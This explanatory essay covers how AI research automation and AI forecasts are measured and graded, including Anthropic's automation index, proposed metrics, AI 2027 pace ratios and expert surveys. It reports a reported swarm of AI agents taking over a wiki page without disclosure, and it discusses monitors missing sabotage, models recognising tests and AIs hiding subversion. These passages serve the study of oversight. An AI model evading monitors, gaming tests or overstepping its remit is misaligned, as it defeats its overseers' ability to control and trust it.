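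Some of the remaining goals are hard for outsiders to grade. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but it has removed parts of the roadmap from the public version to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the complete text. Anthropic also promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027, but it can meet that goal by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

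### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development its own models do. The estimate rates tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the important middle levels. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

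Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, none was at AL5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent doesn't mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much. If the work consisted of 100 kinds of task, and 25 of them were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement would bring all 25 up to AL4 and raise the share from zero to 25 per cent. Progress on the other 75 would not change the share if they remained below AL4.

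Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. If the true share of AL4 work is 20 per cent, and the rater mislabels a tenth of AL4 tasks and a tenth of the others, it will correctly label 18 per cent of all the work as AL4 and wrongly add another 8 per cent, giving a measured share of 26 per cent.

The February figure is somewhat reassuring. If the rater had wrongly promoted one task in ten, it would have reported about 10 per cent even if Claude led nothing, so its false positive rate in February must have been lower. This argument holds only if the same model rated both months by the same rules. Mistakes may also have become more common as more tasks were borderline. Anthropic could settle much of this by having people rate a sample of tasks from both months without seeing the dates.

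Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May, yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast. These figures measure different things and are compatible. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, research would speed up by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. Readers could easily take the headline that AI "leads a quarter" of research to mean a bigger speedup.

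### Fourteen metrics that can check one another

Comparing the index with other measures, such as the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, would make its errors easier to find. For each metric, the last column below suggests which others could expose an error. Some of these pairings, such as using metric 12 to interpret metric 13, come from the paper, and the rest are inferences.

| Metric | How it can mislead | Useful check |
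|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tests | Tests are tidier than real research | 2, 8 |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Results depend on the tasks and people chosen | 8 |
| 3. Share of planted sabotage that monitors catch | The AI acts on instructions, so the test can't show whether it would try unprompted | 4, 10 |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | A model may recognise the test | 10 |
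| 5. Fall in compute needed for a fixed score | Better data or larger scale may be the cause | 12 |
| 6. Staff surveys on productivity | People misjudge their own speed | 2, 8 |
| 7. Surveys on AI's part in major decisions | Staff may play it down | 14 |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Time is not output | 9 |
| 9. Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Reviewers may miss defects | 3 |
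| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert the work | An AI may hide them | 3 |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Hiring also follows funding and strategy | 12, 13 |
| 12. How the company divides its compute | Commercial demand also changes the split | 8 |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Bigger training runs or dearer chips raise it | 12 |
| 14. What AI may do without approval | Staff may not follow the written rules | 7, 10 |

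The index is not on this list, but it is closest to metrics 7 and 8, which track how people use AI in practice. If Claude leads a quarter of the work, time records should show researchers spending less time writing code and more time instructing agents and reviewing their output. If the records show no such shift, the ratings are probably too high.

Anthropic's monitoring figures are the clearest example of a metric that is hard to interpret without another. In August its monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions by the agents, or about one in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Testing the monitor with planted sabotage would help to distinguish the two. If it catches 90 per cent of the planted sabotage, it probably missed about 2,400 harmful decisions in August. If it catches only 10 per cent, it probably missed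 about 190,000. Both estimates assume that every blocked decision was harmful and that real misbehaviour is as easy to spot as the planted kind.

Adding metrics doesn't help if they fail in the same way. Staff surveys on productivity and on major decisions both rely on what employees say, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may distort both metrics 1 and 4. Chan and colleagues also warn that most of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. Research could be almost entirely automated but still depend on people for one task, such as choosing a direction. Automating that task would barely change the metrics but could speed up progress dramatically.

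Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic measures whether its staff understand the work AI does for them. Nor has either company set a level at which these figures would trigger limits. They propose that independent auditors choose an experiment or a code change and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and a team that kept failing would lose its authority to release anything. The auditors would expect them to understand the design thoroughly, but not to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. Such an audit would give a clear answer, but it wouldn't guarantee good research, since a team can fully understand a flawed experiment.

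### What outside evaluators could check

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and may have reasons to overstate automation to impress investors or understate it to keep regulators away. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that these evaluators will have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees.

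With that access, evaluators could rate a random sample of work records without seeing Claude's ratings. If the true share is about 26 per cent, 400 records would be enough to estimate it to within about four percentage points. They could also check that the sample includes work people didn't discuss on Slack. At OpenAI, a similar team could read the sessions the company excluded as uncertain. Evaluators could also grade Anthropic's confidential list of security improvements and publish only the number completed.

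Outside reviews have already had some effect. METR (2026) questioned the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also published a version of its review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make. But the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic already had a more capable one, Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluators who work inside the company all year could keep up with new models better than reviewers who wait for a report.

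These evaluators might also become less independent, because the company gives them access and may pay them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support such evaluators, including who funds them, what access they need and what protects their independence. Until someone settles those questions, it is very important whether evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes.

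### For and against self-set goals

Publishing a goal is useful even if the company grades itself. A public date gives employees an argument for finishing work that would otherwise lose priority to the next product. It also lets outsiders compare the result with the goal. Anyone can see that Anthropic postponed its isolated-network project, whereas the public learned of Meta's internal dates for Behemoth only from leaks. Anthropic also links to an archive of its earlier goals, so readers can check how they were reworded.

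OpenAI's post reports both the intervention rate and what happened when the company restricted work on its Astra model in August, which a purely promotional post would have left out. The computing power used for that class of models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what was freed. This is useful to anyone designing rules to slow AI development, because it suggests that limits on one model may mostly shift work to another. OpenAI argues that the law should require all such companies to track their progress in public.

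The drawback is that a company controls what people learn. The same week as OpenAI's claim, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the incident. A company can also choose goals it expects to meet, or stop work on an important problem because it promised progress on a less important one. In OpenAI's case, some critics would dispute the goal even if progress were measured perfectly, since they don't want anyone to automate AI research yet.

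Companies should still write their own goals, because they know what is feasible and have to do the work, but they could more easily hand the grading to an outside organisation. A company could give that organisation the exact wording on the day of the announcement, have it record every later change, and let it decide whether the company succeeded. OpenAI could have made its October 2025 goal of an AI research intern gradable by adding only a minimum success rate, a sample of tasks and a limit on human help. It still has time to add these to its goal of an AI researcher.

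## How do forecasters tell whether AI is ahead of or behind schedule?

A company can compare its progress with its own plan, but the AI field has no shared plan. Forecasters have to either write a schedule themselves and compare it with what happens, or ask people when they expect milestones to be reached and track how the answers change.

The best-known schedule is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then, over the course of 2027, builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. AI progress could therefore be slower than in the scenario and still match what they expected.

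In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are more useful. If a story contains 30 independent details, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 4 per cent. Counting wrong details would make almost any detailed scenario look bad, so Lifland and his co-authors mainly grade AI 2027 on the pace it predicted.

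### Calculating a pace ratio

A pace ratio divides actual progress by the progress in a scenario over the same period. Suppose a measure rises from 10 to 40 in a year in the scenario, but actually rises only to 20. It has gained 10 points instead of 30, so the ratio is 0.33. If the measure tends to grow exponentially, counting doublings is fairer. It doubled once instead of twice, so the ratio is 0.5.

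In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. The table gives some of its results, from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
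| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best models gained 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain gives a ratio of 0.19. For the valuation, comparing dates is easier. The scenario's date of June is about two months after its publication in April if "June" means the beginning of the month, or nearly three if it means the end. OpenAI took six months, so the ratio is between about a third and a half. The project put it at 44 per cent.

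Progress averaged roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace across all the quantitative measures. A forecaster can turn that ratio into a date by dividing the time the scenario allows for a milestone by it. The scenario reaches full automation of coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The project moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow.

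### Why 65 per cent became 75

The 65 per cent figure depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging all 15 individually gave 75 per cent, with a median of 84. Seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on pace. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight averaged about 53 per cent. The project preferred to average by category first, which gave 58 to 66 per cent.

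AI Futures Project said it made this choice because most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve, not how much compute there will be. That is a sensible reason, but someone forecasting electricity demand would reasonably choose the other average.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and used 75 per cent to work out a date. The estimate rose partly because AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and their valuations had roughly caught up with it, and partly because the graders had changed what they counted. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions because these were old, left out a Chinese company's compute for lack of data, and began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public and internal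 models.

Changes like these can affect the result as much as a year of progress. Suppose five measures have ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. Their average is 0.66, but dropping the lowest raises it to 0.78 without any change in actual progress. Dropping an expired prediction is defensible when estimating how fast AI is moving now, but not when judging how accurate the scenario's predictions were.

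A ratio can also change because someone corrects the starting point. Uplift means how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Suppose the scenario has uplift growing from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, but a later study shows that it started at 1.1. If uplift then reaches 1.3, it has grown by two-thirds of the predicted amount measured from the corrected start, but not at all measured from the scenario's own starting figure. Something like this happened to the project's uplift score, because METR's trial with experienced developers came out after the scenario and suggested that AI had been helping less than the scenario's starting figure implied.

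Whether AI appears ahead of or behind schedule can depend on which version of a prediction is graded. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from one model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve its authors had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for the forecast that readers saw, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

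### Asking experts for dates

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, surveys machine-learning researchers about a list of milestones, but it also avoids the problem of choosing measures by asking them directly when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated nearly all the questions from the 2016 survey, and both went to researchers who had published at the same two conferences, so the answers are unusually easy to compare.

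| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

Experts' forecast date for human-level AI hardly moved in six years. It then came 13 years closer in a single year, as PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the jump, though the 2023 survey also invited authors from more conferences. The wording of the question affects the forecast even more than the year of the survey does. When the 2023 survey asked when every occupation could be fully automated, instead of every task, the answer was 2116 rather than 2047.

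Most surveys question a new sample each time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed people from the 2016 survey three years later and matched the answers of 49 of them. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could easily be chance. The study also found that researchers' dates for several nearer milestones had moved earlier.

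The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, launched in June 2025, repeatedly surveys the same computer scientists, economists, policy experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters mostly as people who finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament. In spring 2026 the panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Quoting 2050 without this condition overstates the panel's confidence. There is a 20 per cent chance that it won't happen before 2100, so the year by which it has an even chance must be later than 2050.

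*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario for AI progress by 2030. The Institute reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. That expert would answer 25 per cent, and the report would present this as a 25 per cent chance of rapid progress.

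### Asking how far the field has come

The economist Robin Hanson asked people who had worked in a subfield of AI for 20 years what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. This question doesn't require researchers to predict anything. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson put his own answer at 5 to 10 per cent for the areas he knew best. Most of the researchers he asked from 2012 onwards said less than 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

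If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same speed, the remaining time is:

20 × (1 − *f*) / *f* years

If a field has covered 10 per cent of the distance in 20 years, it has 180 years left at the same pace. If it has covered 5 per cent, it has 380 years left. The estimate is very sensitive to the fraction when it is small, and to acceleration. If the pace doubles every 20 years, a field that has covered 10 per cent will cover another 20 per cent in the next 20 years and then progress at a rate of 40 per cent per 20 years, so it will finish in about 48 years instead of 180.

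AI Impacts put a similar question to the researchers in its 2016 survey. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates 36 years to human-level AI from all the answers, but 142 years from the answers of people with at least 20 years in their subfield. These people were best placed to judge the past 20 years and may have understood the difficulty better, or they may have chosen slow subfields and stayed in them. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents also said that progress was accelerating, which contradicts the extrapolation's assumption of constant speed.

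Another weakness of Hanson's method is that a researcher who measures progress by the methods of one subfield has little reason to expect a method from outside it to take over. This became clear after 2012, when neural networks trained on large amounts of data transformed translation, speech recognition and image recognition within a few years.

### Prediction platforms

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so the site's forecast dates shift within days of news. The date for "weakly general AI" moved earlier by more than a decade in the first half of 2022. In 2023 and 2024 it was mostly in 2026 or 2027. By late July 2026 it had moved back to 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The date for a more demanding "general AI" was then October 2032.

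The forecast date for a milestone can move later even when forecasters don't think progress has slowed. Suppose they give a milestone a 25 per cent chance of arriving in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027, and a 25 per cent chance of arriving later. The median is the end of 2026. If 2025 passes without it, the chances for 2026, 2027 and later become a third each, and the median moves to the middle of 2027. To keep the median at the end of 2026, forecasters would need to see evidence during 2025 that the milestone was closer than they had thought.

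The people who answer are also self-selected, and most don't work in AI. But the site scores them, so they have a reason to be careful that survey respondents don't have.

### Early on benchmarks, late on broad milestones

AI has often passed difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI an average chance of 2.3 per cent of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark scores suggested the median expert on its current panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

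Yet the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved back during the same period. Both can be right, because a milestone with several conditions is reached only when AI meets all of them. If a system has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of four independent conditions by some date, it has only a 41 per cent chance of meeting all four. The last condition for weakly general AI seems to be the Atari game, which few developers have a reason to attempt, so the later date may reflect the question's conditions more than the pace of AI progress.

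AI can also be behind schedule on a benchmark but ahead of schedule on revenue, as it was in 2025. In a survey about that year, forecasters expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81 per cent. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group overshot on benchmarks but shouldn't change their views much as a result. It also explains why two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI. One thinks high scores mean AI can nearly do the real work, and the other thinks the tests leave out most of what makes the work hard. New scores can't settle that disagreement, but measurements of AI on real work might.

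### Updating on a surprise

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

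Bayes' rule shows how much such a result should count. Take two hypotheses:

- Gradual: AI's contribution to research grows about as the August model expected. The chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November is 4 per cent.
- Rapid: AI's contribution grows much faster. The chance is 30 per cent.

Suppose a forecaster gave the rapid hypothesis a 20 per cent chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 4. The result is 30 / 4 = 7.5 times as likely under that hypothesis, so the new odds are:

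(1 / 4) × 7.5 = 1.875

That is a probability of 65 per cent. Only the 4 per cent figure comes from the real forecast, and the other numbers are for illustration.

The calculation treats METR's estimate of the speed-up as a fact. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which redacted the most important evidence from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that METR would report such a speed-up even if the true one were smaller. The report then has a probability of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.23 under the gradual hypothesis and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.44 under the rapid one. It is only 1.9 times as likely under the rapid hypothesis, so the probability of that hypothesis rises from 20 to 32 per cent. Two people who both started at 20 per cent could end up at 65 and 32 per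 cent because one trusts the report more.

A missed milestone shifts the odds the other way. If a milestone had a 60 per cent chance under the rapid hypothesis and a 20 per cent chance under the gradual one, missing it would multiply the odds of the rapid hypothesis against the gradual one by 40 / 80, or one half.

Lifland and colleagues updated in a similar way, by keeping only the simulated futures in their model that matched the speed-up. In those futures, the median arrival date for a "superhuman AI researcher" is February 2027. However, this method is limited to futures that the model can produce, and a result this unlikely under the model is also a sign that something in the model is wrong. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. After also considering simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, they all expected this milestone in 2027 unless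 companies or governments deliberately slow down.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same evidence and was less sure. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of that milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warned that small changes in acceleration shift the dates dramatically. He also thought many people should have updated their views months earlier, since the companies had been reporting much the same thing.

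### Selective grading and shared evidence

People who publish grades for predictions usually choose which predictions to grade and how to mark them. The State of AI Report (2026), for example, recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten predictions for the year. Its success rate is 20 per cent if partial hits count for nothing, 45 per cent if they count as half and 70 per cent if they count in full.

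Forecasters who did badly may also never publish a grading of their predictions. Someone else can instead collect predictions from many people, as *2025 in AI predictions* does. It includes a forecast that gave a 60 per cent chance of an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025, which none did. Because that forecast gives a probability, it can be scored. The usual penalty is the square of the error, here 0.6² = 0.36, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

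Sometimes the most accurate grade for a prediction is "open". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an earlier set of predictions about AI, marks "AGI by 2027" as open and a later intelligence explosion as pending. Some predictions may never be settled. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that benchmarks and revenue get strict grades, while nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

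Correlated measures are a subtler problem. If seven compute predictions all depend on the same chip supply, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. In August, Kokotajlo became more confident because extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for automated coding. But the same few people had chosen the inputs, and they acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views. Their forecasts then moved sharply within three months, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

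The reaction to METR's report carries the same risk. Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, all published alarming conclusions within weeks, largely in response to one investigation. In the example, counting two of these as independent results would multiply the odds by 7.5 twice and raise the probability to 93 per cent.

### Unknown end points and missing consequences

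Forecasting a date from a pace ratio also requires an estimate of how much progress remains. In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With an end point of 32, as in AI Futures Project's full model, it takes 25 months. The end point is far more uncertain for time horizons, because the project doubts that any finite task length corresponds to full automation.

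The end points may be hard to observe. The project's "superhuman AI researcher" arrives when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so in 2028 people could still disagree about whether this milestone arrived in 2027.

AI can also reach a milestone without having the effects that made the milestone important. METR measured Anthropic's progress mainly by scores on well-specified tests. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He also calculates that *AI 2027* overestimates by a factor of more than 100 the length of task that AI can reliably complete in real research. This calculation has the same problems as his other comparisons. Still, if research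 at AI companies is going twice as fast, the effects should soon appear outside test scores.

The best protection is to write down the expected consequence together with the milestone. *AI 2027* did this to some extent by predicting revenue as well as benchmark scores. OpenAI's revenue passed the scenario's figure in the same year that coding scores fell well short of the scenario's prediction. A forecaster who had treated the benchmark as a precondition for the revenue would have been wrong about both.
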